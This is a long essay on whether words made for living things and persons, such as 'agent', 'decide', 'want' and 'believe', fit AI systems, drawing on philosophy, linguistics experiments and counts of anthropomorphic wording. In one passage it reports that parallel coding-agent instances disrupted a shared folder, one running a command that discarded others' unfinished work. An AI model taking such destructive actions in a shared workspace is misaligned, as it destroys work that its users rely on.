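# Describing artificial agents with concepts made for organisms and persons

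## What an artificial agent is, and what it means to fit a category only in part

An artificial agent is a human-made system that takes in information, selects actions and carries them out with little step-by-step human direction. Examples include self-driving cars, programs that buy and sell shares, and chatbots that can operate a computer. People mostly describe these systems with words first used for animals and people. They say that a car "decides" to brake, an assistant "wants" more detail, or a program is "autonomous". Philosophers and engineers dispute how far such words are true of machines, and how using them regardless affects research, users and the law.

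### A coding agent

Coding agents, which write and change software, are a convenient example because their makers have published the details. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), who works at OpenAI, describes the company's coding agent, Codex. It consists of a language model, written instructions, a set of tools and a loop. The language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its makers usually train it further to follow instructions.

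Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, to use Bolin's example. A program on the user's machine, called the "harness", combines the request with the instructions, a list of the available tools, notes on which folders the agent may write to, and the name of the current folder. It sends all of this to the model as one long text. The model can only respond by producing more text. If that text is a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints the README, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the long text and sends the whole thing back. This can repeat hundreds of times. It stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool request, and nothing more happens until the user writes again.

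The model keeps nothing from one round to the next, so Codex sends the full history with every request. When the history nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

Bolin puts a loop of this kind at the heart of every AI agent, and several loops can run at once. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used Claude, the model made by his employer, Anthropic, to translate a program of 535,496 lines from one programming language into another in eleven days. At one stage he had 64 copies running, sixteen in each of four separate folders. Each copy was an instance, meaning one running conversation or task that uses the model. Some instances wrote code. Others were told to assume that the code was wrong and to find out how, and they saw the changes but not the reasoning of the instance that wrote them.

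### Two uses of "agent"

Engineers would hardly question whether an artificial system is an agent. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) define an agent as something that acts in an environment, and give worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, robots, humans, companies and countries as examples. They judge an agent "solely by how it acts". In the first edition of their textbook, under the heading *Agents*, they also counted the wind, gravity and a lamp as agents. They called agents with preferences purposive, but added that whether to treat a dog as purposive depends on what one is modelling. On this account, a thermostat also has preferences, though they are often its designer's.

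In the 1995 edition of their widely used textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that this includes every program if input counts as sensing and output as acting. Their own definition requires a system to act over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in ways that affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because it runs once and its output normally doesn't affect its later input, but a thermostat and a bacterium both do. Franklin and Graesser accept these two results with good humour, as a risk of offering any definition. In the textbook's 2010 edition, quoted by Symons and Abumusab (2024) in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Russell and Norvig grant that every program does something,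 but they expect a computer agent to operate autonomously, perceive its environment, persist for a long time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals.

The coding agent meets nearly all of these conditions. The one real doubt is whether it creates goals, as Russell and Norvig require, because the user supplies the main goal and the model at most breaks it into smaller ones.

Philosophers tend to start elsewhere, from the difference between acting and merely behaving. A sneeze is behaviour. A wave to a friend is an action, because the person meant it and could say why. On the view that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made standard around 1960, an agent acts on intentions, and some philosophers add that it must act for reasons. If that is right, as Symons and Abumusab observe, most of the things that computer scientists call agents are no such thing. (They do not think that it is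 right, at least as a test for machines.)

Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, sees a tension between the two uses. They differ in how much follows from the word. Calling a thing an agent in Poole and Mackworth's sense implies only that it does something. A follower of Davidson who calls it an agent also means that it has aims and acts for reasons, and a listener may then wonder whether it deserves praise or blame. Both speakers can be right by their own definitions, but it is a mistake to accept the word in the engineer's sense and then draw the philosopher's conclusions.

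In ordinary English, an agent can also be someone who acts in another's place with permission, as an estate agent does. Franklin and Graesser found this sense behind some of the definitions of software agents that they collected. It suits the coding agent rather well, since the notes on permitted folders are literally a grant of permission.

### Partial fit

Categories are useful because they let people infer what they have not seen. Someone who hears that there is a dog behind a door knows that it gets hungry, can feel pain, and will die within twenty years or so. A robot dog may bark and fetch, but calling it a dog without qualification would lead people to infer wrongly that it needs food.

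A thing fits a category in part when some of the inferences that the category normally supports hold for it and others fail. A robot dog, for example, fetches but does not get hungry. This differs from a borderline case, such as a reddish-orange scarf. "Sort of red" describes the scarf's color well enough that there is little to add, but "sort of a dog" leaves out which inferences about dogs hold for the robot.

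Whether the coding agent fully fits the category "agent" therefore depends on what people infer from the word. It fits completely in Poole and Mackworth's sense, because that sense implies so little about the things it covers. But if people hear "agent" and think of a programmer at the next desk, they will draw the same conclusions about the coding agent as they would about the programmer, and several of these are sound.

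Like a programmer, the coding agent can try something else when it meets an obstacle. The error message goes into the text for the next round, so it can affect the model's next command.

A programmer's conduct also follows from her assignment, so anyone who knows the assignment can roughly predict it. Sumner's method depended on this. The same model wrote code when told to write it and looked for faults when told to find them. It found real faults, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

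Sumner's instances also got in each other's way, as programmers who share a workspace do. About two minutes into the first full run, one instance set aside unfinished changes in the shared folder, another brought them back, and then a command was run that discards such changes altogether. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands, as an office manager might have done.

Other conclusions that hold for a human programmer fail for the model. A programmer remembers in the afternoon what she did in the morning, but the model depends on the harness to send the record again. Codex even allows a change of model between requests, and the new model then works from a history of things it never did. The whole system, harness included, does remember, but one component holds the memory and another chooses the next step, which is not how anyone pictures a colleague. Whether "it" is an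 agent may therefore depend on whether "it" means the model or the whole system. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, does not count a system as an agent if it keeps no state between interactions. This rule excludes the model alone but can still include the model together with its harness.

With artificial agents, one name doesn't imply one individual. "Anna wrote the code" implies that Anna was busy while she wrote it and is the wrong person to review it afterwards. "Claude wrote the code" has the same grammar, but Claude can write dozens of other files at the same time, and another instance of Claude can review the code. That review is apparently useful because the reviewing instance hasn't seen the reasoning that led the writing instance into its mistakes.

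Lastly, a programmer has needs that continue after the task is over, such as eating and keeping her job. The coding agent's loop ends when it sends its closing message, and nothing in the design Bolin describes has to be kept going, fed or protected until the next request arrives.

The same split can occur within a single verb. Sumner says that the Claude that wrote the code "wants the code to get accepted", and that this is why a different instance should review it. The remark may well be correct as a forecast that an instance will go too easy on its own work. The bugs that the reviewers caught do not establish this, though, because a fresh reader told to assume the worst would find bugs in unbiased work too. Nothing Sumner describes supports the further claim that the writing instance would be disappointed by a rejection, or would still care about the code the next day. He may not have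 meant that, but the word "wants" still suggests it.

### How the words came into use

In a 1950 article, the mathematician Alan Turing called the question whether machines can think too meaningless to deserve discussion. He predicted that by the end of the century the use of words would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension* (Fossa 2021) compares this with an earlier passage in the article, where Turing says it would be absurd to settle the question by polling people on how they use "machine" and "think". The two passages are compatible, because a change in usage can make a sentence unremarkable without making true the conclusions people used to draw from it.

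The word "agent" came into AI later. Although it now suggests acting without a script, Bent traces it to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and two colleagues on program units called actors, each "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script".

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that all such anthropomorphic language did harm. In *On anthropomorphism in science*, a talk to philosophers, Dijkstra (1985) described walking out of a conference lecture after one sentence, which began "When this guy wants to talk to that guy" and referred to two components of a computer network. He held that any likeness between a person and a thing is negligible compared with the differences, and that once we describe the thing in human terms, we "lose our control" over which human connotations come along. He also objected that programmers who identify with a component start to follow it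 through time, step by step, so the number of cases they must consider explodes and their designs end up full of bugs.

His point about connotations holds up better today than his point about likeness. "Negligible" was a fair word for the likeness between two network components and two guys, but it is much less fair for the likeness between a person and a system that reads an error message and tries another command. Real likenesses make the problem of control worse, though, because each inference that turns out to be sound encourages people to trust the next one.

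Some researchers chose the word "agent" because it covers both animals and machines, which they wanted to study together. Bryson (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, recalls that decades ago Pattie Maes, perhaps among others, argued for using it for both animals and "animats", or artificial animals, so that people could easily express the concerns that natural and artificial intelligence share. In *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (1994), Maes defines an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment. Her examples are a vacuuming robot, a program that searches computer networks for data, and an actor in an animated world. She credits much of the approach to ethology, the study of animal behaviour.

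People soon disagreed about what "agent" meant. In 1996, Franklin and Graesser collected ten competing definitions, along with a list of frequently asked questions whose compilers declined to define the word. A year earlier, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings had warned, in a passage that Bent quotes, that "agent" might become a "noise term". In her slides, Bryson (2026) counts any vector of change as an agent, including chemical agents, and reserves "moral agent" for those whom a society considers responsible for their actions. Users of the new systems are less careful about what they assume, and she describes experienced builders watching in horror as people give their passwords and credit cards to agents that no one has validated.

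Fossa claims that when people describe artificial agents in words made for living things, they put the agents in categories that fit them only in part. This makes it harder to say what is distinctive about artificial agency, and so harder to give such systems a suitable place in thought and in society.

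## The argument that borrowed words hide what is distinctive

Fossa's argument begins with the words that people reject. An artificial agent is an artefact, so the obvious vocabulary for it is the vocabulary of tools. Yet someone who calls a self-driving car a tool, in the same sense as a hammer or a dishwasher, leaves out what made the car worth discussing, which is that it gets on with the job alone. Fossa thinks that speakers notice the gap and fill it with words for whoever did the job before. The car then "drives itself", as if there were a driver somewhere inside, and a recommendation program "knows" what its users like. (He moves from tools to living things rather fast. Companies and governments also decide and promise, and words for them could have been a third source, though most of those words started with persons too.)

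Fossa uses the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance to explain the choice of words. On this idea, things can share a name because of many overlapping likenesses, even if no one feature is common to all. He thinks engineers built the likeness to organisms into artificial agents. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, distinguished in 1964 between pictorial images, which look like their originals, and operative images, which perform their originals' functions and can replace them. A portrait of a clerk is a pictorial image, and a program that processes the clerk's invoices is an operative one. According to Fossa, only organisms carried out tasks unsupervised while adjusting to changes around them, so engineers who wanted machines to do the same had nothing else to copy. Stories also encouraged the use of biomorphic words, meaning words ordinarily used for living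 things. People have imagined artefacts that behave like living things since the *Iliad*, and science fiction has continued to describe them in these words.

Language models acquired much of their likeness to people from text that people wrote. Nobody designed them to copy human functions one at a time. Their output contains many phrases such as "I think" and "I'd like to", so a user who describes a chatbot in biomorphic words may just be repeating the chatbot's wording.

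Fossa distinguishes two ways of relating an artificial agent to an organism. Analogy treats the machine as an imitation, like the original in some respects and unlike it in others, so anyone comparing the two has to specify which. Homology treats it as a duplicate, to which everything we say of the original applies in the same words. He thinks the problem is that once people have borrowed a word, they drift from analogy to homology, because they chose the word for the likeness and nothing in it reminds them of the differences. The word "autonomous", for example, doesn't indicate how a vacuum cleaner's autonomy differs from a teenager's.

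He finds signs of unease about this in scholarly writing, where authors put the words in inverted commas or write "e-trust", "robotrust" or "TRUST" in capitals. These spellings show that specialists find the plain word unsatisfactory, but they are awkward evidence for him because an author who writes "e-trust" has evidently noticed the difference. If there is an unnoticed drift, it must happen mainly among readers, or among the same specialists when they stop using the marks.

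According to the argument, this drift leads people to file the machine under a category, such as "agent", that it fits only in part. They then check whether it has the features of older members of the category, and are slow to notice features that none of those members had. People also make worse decisions when they describe the machine badly. Fossa expects users to look for love, care or trustworthiness where there is none, and society to organise its dealings with these systems around a mistaken picture of them.

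A possible example is the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual, which Timaite and Castelle find in decades of AI research and contest in *Agents without Agency*. The assumption comes easily because the standard case of agency is one person with one body. It is much less natural for 64 instances of one model working in four folders, where one of the first questions is how many agents there are.

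### Machine meanings in words for people

Fossa also describes a reverse effect, in which applying a word to machines can change how people understand its older uses. He mentions programs that use a measurable proxy to score human virtues such as loyalty or dependability. Because technical criteria are usually easier to measure and control, people may come to treat the proxy as the virtue itself.

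In *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, Floridi and Nobre (2024) trace a similar exchange between two sciences. AI researchers took "learning", "memory", "neuron" and "attention" from the study of minds and brains. Brain scientists and psychologists took "encoding", "channel", "circuit" and "parallel processing" from computing and information theory. Ulric Neisser's 1967 book, which launched cognitive psychology, compared the psychologist's task to finding out how someone had programmed a computer. Floridi and Nobre grant that this borrowing has been very successful. They object that some neuroscientists now find brain activity that tracks a variable in a mathematical model, and then write as if the brain were running the mathematics.

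If one group describes computers as brains and another describes brains as computers, the descriptions will match. The match can look like a discovery about brains and computers, even though part of it results only from borrowing words in both directions.

Some borrowed words keep less of their original meaning than readers might assume. In psychology, attention means giving priority to signals that matter for what one is doing. In a language model, it is a calculation of how much weight each word in the text should get. Floridi and Nobre call the similarities "superficial and negligible". That seems too strong, since both involve weighting some inputs above others, but little else that psychologists know about attention applies to language models.

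Language models may have sped up the spread of machine concepts to descriptions of people. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) defines its title term as the biased belief that human thinking works like a large language model. It is a special case of mechanomorphism, a term R. H. Waters introduced in 1948 for interpreting human behaviour in concepts made for machines. Capraro suspects that because models can talk like humans, people infer that humans may think like models. The inference fails because different processes can produce similar output. He says there is no direct evidence yet on how common the belief is or what effects it has. Big Think's *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is* reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth worries about people who say that maybe humans are just "stochastic parrots", a phrase critics applied to language models. This shows that some people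 say it, though some of them may be joking.

A return flow of meaning to humans can also teach people something. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the philosopher Carrie Figdor's book *Pieces of Mind*, when Donald Griffin discovered echolocation in bats, people thought the word did not apply to humans. There is now some reason to think that humans can echolocate too, though not in the way bats do. A word first used for another species helped to reveal a human ability, and researchers kept track of how the human ability differs from the bat's. Fossa could accept this, but he objects to treating the new sense as the true or most scientific meaning of the old word, so that whatever it leaves out of human life no longer seems to matter.

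### Why Fossa thinks nobody can opt out

If biomorphic words do so much harm, people could try to stop using them. Fossa considers three alternatives and expects none of them to replace biomorphic words. Inverted commas and odd spellings sound forced. The formal language of computer science and a vocabulary invented from scratch are both too technical for most people, and anyone explaining their terms has to use ordinary words anyway.

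Fossa's deeper reason is that people who automate a task have to start from some description of it, and the description they have is of a living thing doing it. Nobody could have planned a self-driving car without thinking about driving. So words for living things were part of the design work before anyone used them to describe or sell the result. He calls the whole practice the "game of semantic extension" and says that its court is ordinary language, which, unlike a tennis court, we cannot leave.

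Floridi and Nobre call the name "artificial intelligence" a marketing move by John McCarthy, who named the field. It was one, but a story they quote from him rather supports his choice, because the more sober names had not made clear what the subject was. In the early 1950s, McCarthy and Claude Shannon were collecting papers that they hoped would launch the field. Shannon thought "artificial intelligence" too flashy, so they settled on "automata studies", and McCarthy was greatly disappointed when the papers that arrived were about automata. He used the flashy name when he needed money for a summer study in 1956. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried "complex information processing", which McCarthy thought too neutral to identify anything.

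Some plain technical words do catch on, so "nobody can opt out" is too strong if it means that they never do. "Token" and "training data" have spread well beyond engineering, and Capraro fears that people will start using such terms about themselves. Writers can therefore avoid borrowed words one at a time, though they rarely avoid all of them. Someone who explains that a model only "predicts the next token" still pairs a technical noun with a verb for something people do.

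Fossa advises using the words attentively. A speaker who calls a machine creative or autonomous should make clear under what conditions the word applies, how far it applies and what it is for. The speaker should also look for the differences that the word hides and watch for changes in its older uses. In *Literally speaking or in inverted commas?* (2019), a set of slides with an earlier version of the argument, Fossa recommended promoting "determinate" extension and resisting the indeterminate kind. His example is creativity, a word that people once kept for gods, then extended to human beings and now to artistic robots, so extending a word is not wrong in itself.

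Fossa tries to avoid both strictly policing speech, which he thinks would produce jargon and confusion, and letting usage decide everything. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has asked whether, if more people said that machines make works of art, anyone would have an objective basis for telling them they were wrong. Fossa answers that meanings can be extended but are still definite enough for some extensions to be better than others.

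In the sentence "The coding agent decided to run the tests again," the word "decided" applies because the model produced that command when it could have produced others, and would probably have produced a different one if the earlier output had been different. The word helps a user understand what happened and what may come next. It gives no ground for thinking that anyone is now committed to the decision, or could be called to account for it tomorrow. Explaining this takes three sentences, more than most speakers will use to qualify one verb. Fossa also gives no test for which differences matter, and there are always indefinitely many, including some that nobody needs to be warned about, such as the agent's lack of arms.

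Floridi and Nobre are more pessimistic about reform but more optimistic about the outcome. They think that nobody can direct a language, but that knowledge corrects it in time. People still say that the sun rises, though hardly anyone believes that it travels round the Earth. They still measure engines in horsepower without attributing the properties of horses to them. Floridi and Nobre hope that people will one day treat "AI" the same way and stop looking for psychological properties in computers.

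Horsepower seems to me a better example of what Fossa recommends than of language correcting itself. James Watt watched horses at work in mines and defined one horsepower as 550 foot-pounds per second. He quantified a single respect in which horses and engines are comparable, and the unit supports no other inference about horses. Nobody has done this for "intelligent" or "wants". Floridi and Nobre also assume that there is nothing psychological to find in the machine, just as there are no hooves in the engine. That is a separate claim, and knowing how the machine works does not settle it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that people are often too quick to conclude that a description of a system's mechanism makes descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires redundant.

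### Whether a shared word really hides differences

Fossa's claim that borrowed words hide differences needs a restriction, because people say that both birds and aircraft fly without confusing the two. They know a good deal about birds and aircraft apart from the verb, and can easily see how they differ. The claim may hold only where people know little about a thing apart from the words used to describe it. Few users know much about a language model apart from what people say about it and what it writes.

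Experiments on ambiguous words suggest a further condition. In *Reasoning with Polysemes*, Fischer, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024) studied words with several related senses, one of them much more common than the others. For example, "the ship looks small to Eve" usually implies that Eve believes it is small, but "looks" can also describe only how the ship appears to her. Participants read short stories, such as one in which ships far out at sea look small to Eve. The last sentence said that she thought the ships were either small or big. Readers who apply the common knowledge that distant ships look smaller than they are should find the second ending at least as plausible as the first.

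Many readers judged the stories wrongly. In the first experiment, 175 people rated stories for plausibility, and on average they preferred the ending in which the viewer is fooled. In the second, only 4 of 45 psychology students avoided the mistake. The third experiment mixed the same stories with others in which the setting gave no clue either way, and 26 of 48 students judged correctly. Eye-tracking showed that these students spent longer than the others rereading the phrase that prompts the wrong inference. Fischer and colleagues conclude that both groups drew the inference at first and that those who judged correctly then worked harder to suppress it. They think the unclear stories led students to reflect, but they reached that explanation after seeing the results and treat it as a hypothesis.

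They expect such errors when a word's common sense brings a rich picture to mind and its rarer sense needs only part of that picture. "Want" seems to meet this condition, since it usually brings to mind someone with feelings about the outcome, while of a program it may mean only that the program tends to bring something about. "Fly" seems to meet it less well, because people often hear about flying aircraft. By the same reasoning, engineers who talk about software agents all day may be less prone to the mistake than their customers. All of this is extrapolation, since no one in these experiments read about machines. Other researchers have directly measured whether human-like wording changes beliefs about AI.

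The results also cast some doubt on Fossa's advice. Fischer (2020), in *Conceptual control*, finds that for some words, people cannot reason entirely correctly with a new sense even after someone has explained it to them. Fischer and Engelhardt (2020), in *Lingering stereotypes*, report that competent speakers sometimes draw inferences that they know to be inappropriate. After reading sentences such as "Joe saw the risks", for example, readers still tended to infer that the risks were in front of Joe. Defining a word on the first page of a paper therefore gives only weak protection against such inferences. Reflection probably does help, as Fossa hopes, but in the third experiment nearly half the students went wrong even with something to prompt it.

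### Figdor's literalism

Figdor would deny that many of these words are borrowed. Biologists write in peer-reviewed journals that fruit flies and plants make decisions and that neurons have preferences. In *1. The Problem*, the first of four blog posts about her book, Figdor proposes that we take such statements literally, with "decide" referring to the same thing in a fly as in a person. On this view, which she calls literalism, the claim that flies decide is true or false in the ordinary way, and it could be false. She also thinks that words for activities extend to new domains more readily than words for objects. If so, "decides" might apply naturally to a machine even if "colleague" did not. "Agent" is hard to classify because it is a noun that means something that acts.

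Figdor bases part of her case on mathematical models. In the drift-diffusion model of choice, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a limit that triggers the choice. Psychologists developed the model for humans, but it also fits the behaviour of fruit flies. Figdor compares the present situation with the arrival of the periodic table, which gave chemists objective grounds for deciding what counted as an instance of a substance. People first learned what seeing is from their own case, but they accept that the mantis shrimp really sees, though its eyes are very unlike human eyes. In the same way, she argues, human deciding may turn out to be one variety of deciding and not the standard for it. Figdor writes in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that the current restriction to biology is empirical and "may well be temporary" given advances in AI.

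Other philosophers have attacked the premises. Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a literalist*, objects that Figdor relies on controversial interpretations of scientific models, and that even if these were right, they would not show that psychological words are changing radically. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Reply to Figdor*, argues that her defence assumes what it should prove. In Figdor's view, the strongest alternative is that "decide" has a separate technical sense when applied to flies. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she asks defenders of this alternative for a reason to separate the two senses that doesn't already take the human case as the standard. The Notre Dame review suggests an option that she leaves out, which is that a fly's capacity might be similar to ours without being the same capacity or a lesser version of it.

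Fossa can concede this dispute to Figdor and keep most of his argument, because literalism is about what a word refers to and he is worried about what people infer from it. Even if "see" is literally true of the mantis shrimp, someone who concludes that it sees the colours we see is mistaken, and the literal truth of "it sees" made that mistake easier. Figdor separates what is necessary for a capacity from the "bells and whistles" of its human form. Applying her view to an artificial agent would require finding out which features of human deciding are bells and whistles, which is very close to the work Fossa wants done.

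He warns that if people drop the inverted commas and use the words literally, illusions and harmful consequences will follow. He has to weaken that warning, because Figdor's examples show that a word can be literally true of two very different things, so literal use need not be homology in his sense. The mistake is to assume that because the same word applies to both things, everything else associated with it does too.

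### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a different reason to think that mental words can apply to artificial agents without a change of meaning. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, with whatever beliefs and desires best fit what it has done so far. For example, someone playing chess against a program can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. On a strong version of this view, a system has beliefs if treating it as rational predicts its actions well enough, and there is no further question whether the beliefs are real. Figdor points out that such a test cannot separate humans from non-humans in principle.

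Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the idea into an experiment. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each case they put sixteen questions to the model. Some asked how probable the event was. Others asked for a decision, sometimes as a bet and sometimes with stated costs for each kind of error. Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all sixteen answers with a single number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed that

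log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*, with β greater than 0.

The constants α and β depend only on the question, and *z* depends only on the case. A higher *z* must therefore always make "yes" more likely, and α and β together set the value of *z* above which "yes" is the more likely answer. If a model had nothing like a stable belief about the patient, a *z* estimated from some of its answers would not help predict the rest.

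The predictions were accurate for the most capable models, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. They were much less accurate for weaker models, whose answers shifted with the framing. Many of these models needed a higher *z* to say "yes" when the same choice was presented as a bet. So "belief" meets Dennett's standard for some language models and much less clearly for others.

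The same researchers then asked whose belief it was. They had two models, neither among the strongest tested, reason about the same case several times, and took several probability estimates after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case depended on which stretch of reasoning came before. Instances of one model shared much of their outlook, but they also reached different beliefs from the same facts. A person can change her mind while thinking something over, but she cannot think it over several times at once and hold a different opinion from each.

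*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds the intentional stance often useful for language models, but notes that beliefs are in some ways harder to attribute to them than to people or animals. A change in the surrounding text easily alters what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An observer may therefore be unsure whether a statement expresses the model's belief or a character's.

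Dennett's stance supports inferences about what the system will do. People who hear "it believes" also tend to assume that there is one continuous believer who will hold the same view in the next conversation. His stance does not support that assumption, which is often false for language models.

These findings also count against one step in Fossa's argument. He holds that biomorphic words make it harder to find what is peculiar to artificial agents. Smolin and Wilder found such a peculiarity by taking a biomorphic word, saying exactly what would follow if it applied, and checking. If they had refused to speak of beliefs, they would have had no reason to ask whether five instances share one. Fossa would call this thinking by analogy and approve of it. But then the harm comes from leaving a borrowed word's implications untested, and testing them can be a good way to find differences.

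### Likeness by descent

Fossa uses "homology" and "analogy" to describe how far a likeness goes, whereas biologists use them to describe where it came from. In biology, structures are homologous if they derive from the same structure in a common ancestor. A human arm, a whale's flipper and a bat's wing are homologous, though they do very different jobs. The wings of birds and insects are analogous because they do the same job but evolved separately.

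By the biologist's standard, an aircraft is a clear case of analogy. Language models are harder to classify because human text shaped them. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a study of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, attributes the model's skill at analogies entirely to training to predict what people wrote, and calls that skill "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence". Nothing suggests that the model would have developed the skill without such text, as humans apparently did at some point in their evolution. This is an unusual kind of descent, because the model inherits from what people produced but shares no parts with them, much as a plaster cast takes its shape from a face but has no muscles.

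Some of the likeness may have another source. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) notes that language models and computer-vision systems organize concepts in similar ways, and suggests that they do so because they represent the same world. The likeness would then be closer to that between the wings of birds and insects, which evolved separately. Measuring likeness alone cannot show which explanation is right. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compared how people and models completed 846 word analogies. On a measure of similarity in meaning, two halves of the human answers scored 0.898 against each other, while the closest model scored 0.825 against the human answers. The answers were broadly alike but still distinguishable, as one would expect under either explanation.

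Biologists often look for details that a structure's present function does not require. The finger bones in a whale's flipper support and stiffen it, but they follow the same pattern as the bones of a hand, which swimming does not require. The equivalent in a language model would be a human quirk that its tasks do not require. For example, a language model trained on people's writing may well repeat their superstitions, but there is no reason to expect this of a chess program built only to win.

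For language models, calling the likeness homology in the biological sense is partly right, and people should expect human traits that no engineer intended. But this does not make a model a duplicate of a person, just as the finger bones in a bat's wing do not give it the abilities of a human hand. Descent from text best supports inferences about things people put into writing, such as their arguments and prejudices. It is a much poorer guide to hunger or tiredness, because people have written about both at length, and a model can describe them convincingly without needing food or rest.

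## Evidence on whether human-like wording changes research and users' beliefs

Fossa claims that borrowed words hide what is distinctive about machines. He supports this mostly with examples, but researchers can count or test parts of the claim, and each part needs its own evidence. Human-like wording might be very common without changing anyone's beliefs. It might mislead the public but not engineers, who know how the systems work. Engineers might also overlook good methods because they think of models as people, even if they word their papers carefully.

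### How common the wording is

English speakers call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, turned this habit into a measure. Their program takes a sentence about a piece of technology and hides the words that name it. A small language model, RoBERTa, then estimates how likely each pronoun is to fill the gap. In its simplest form, the score of a sentence *s* is

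A(*s*) = log [ P("he" or "she") / P("it") ],

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose RoBERTa gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.06 and gives "it" 0.02. The ratio is 3, so the score is about 1.1. If the two probabilities were swapped, the score would be −1.1, and if they were equal it would be 0.

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) examined 158,847 computer-science abstracts that mention a system, network or model. It counted an abstract as containing human-like wording if at least one sentence scored above 0 for it. The share of such abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

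The levels are harder to interpret than the changes. In a separate collection of 41,836 computational linguistics abstracts, Ibrahim and Cheng found that the share with human-like wording rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. That 11% is hard to reconcile with the 34% for computer science as a whole a month later, because Cheng and colleagues had found more human-like wording in language research than in other large areas of computer science. The level presumably depends heavily on which papers and terms the program checks.

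In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025), human readers found far more of this wording. Students labelled the sentences of about 600 abstracts from one 2022 conference, and an academic made the final decisions. They separated explicit cases, such as a model that "understands" or "knows", from ambiguous ones, such as a model that "learnt" something, which a specialist would read as a technical term and a newcomer might not. By the paper's counts, 64% of the abstracts contained at least one case of either kind (its summary says 74%, which doesn't match the counts), but only 12.6% contained an explicit one. Most of this wording is therefore the ambiguous kind, which specialists hardly notice. Explicit cases were more common in news, appearing in 23 of 49 articles.

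AnthroScore's scores correlated only weakly with these labels, at 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement. One reason is that the program often hides too much. In the phrase "malicious AI", it also hides "malicious", the word that makes the phrase human-like. Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025), in *AnthroSet*, found that AnthroScore caught about 11% of phrases that give a system a human role, such as "AI coach". However, they counted a phrase as caught only if it scored above 1, a stricter rule than Ibrahim and Cheng's.

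The program also counts sentences that it arguably shouldn't. The verbs typical of high-scoring sentences include "train" and "prompt", which are ordinary words for what engineers do to language models, so part of the rise may only reflect more papers about training and prompting. One high-scoring sentence begins "Large language models don't actually think". Its score of 1.9 means that a human pronoun is rated nearly seven times as likely as "it", although its point is that models are not like people.

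The rise itself is probably real. Shardlow and colleagues trained a different program on their human labels and ran it on 44,870 abstracts from 1990 to 2023, and the average score went up at every conference they examined. Their program is also far from perfect, since its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the labels. In *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer*, Shardlow et al. (2025) built a related detector for single sentences, which reached 0.564 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. People have trouble with the task too. In one of Lonke and colleagues' samples, agreement between annotators was 0.92 on clear cases but 0.39 when borderline cases were included, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

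Counts of this kind cannot show what an author believed, whether the description was wrong, or how readers understood it. One of Cheng and colleagues' high-scoring examples describes a system that "must decide" whether to admit or reject a job, which seems unlikely to mislead anyone.

### Whether the wording changes what people believe

To find out how wording affects readers, researchers have to change the wording and keep the rest of the description the same. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, did this with 954 people and eight pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two legal advisers. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, had a human-like description and the other had a plain one. About 640 of the participants said which product they would trust for their own use. They chose the product with the human-like description 2,544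 times (51%) and the one with the plain description 2,441 times (49%), a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14).

The results varied by product. People tended to prefer the human-like descriptions of recommendation programs and personal assistants. For drones, they preferred the plain descriptions in the first study, but not clearly in the second. With this many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. In their comments, participants mostly discussed what could go wrong, and one trusted AI more to transport goods than to transport people. Random assignment stops such preferences from biasing the result, but participants choosing between products as different as a lorry and a bus may pay little attention to the verbs used to describe them.

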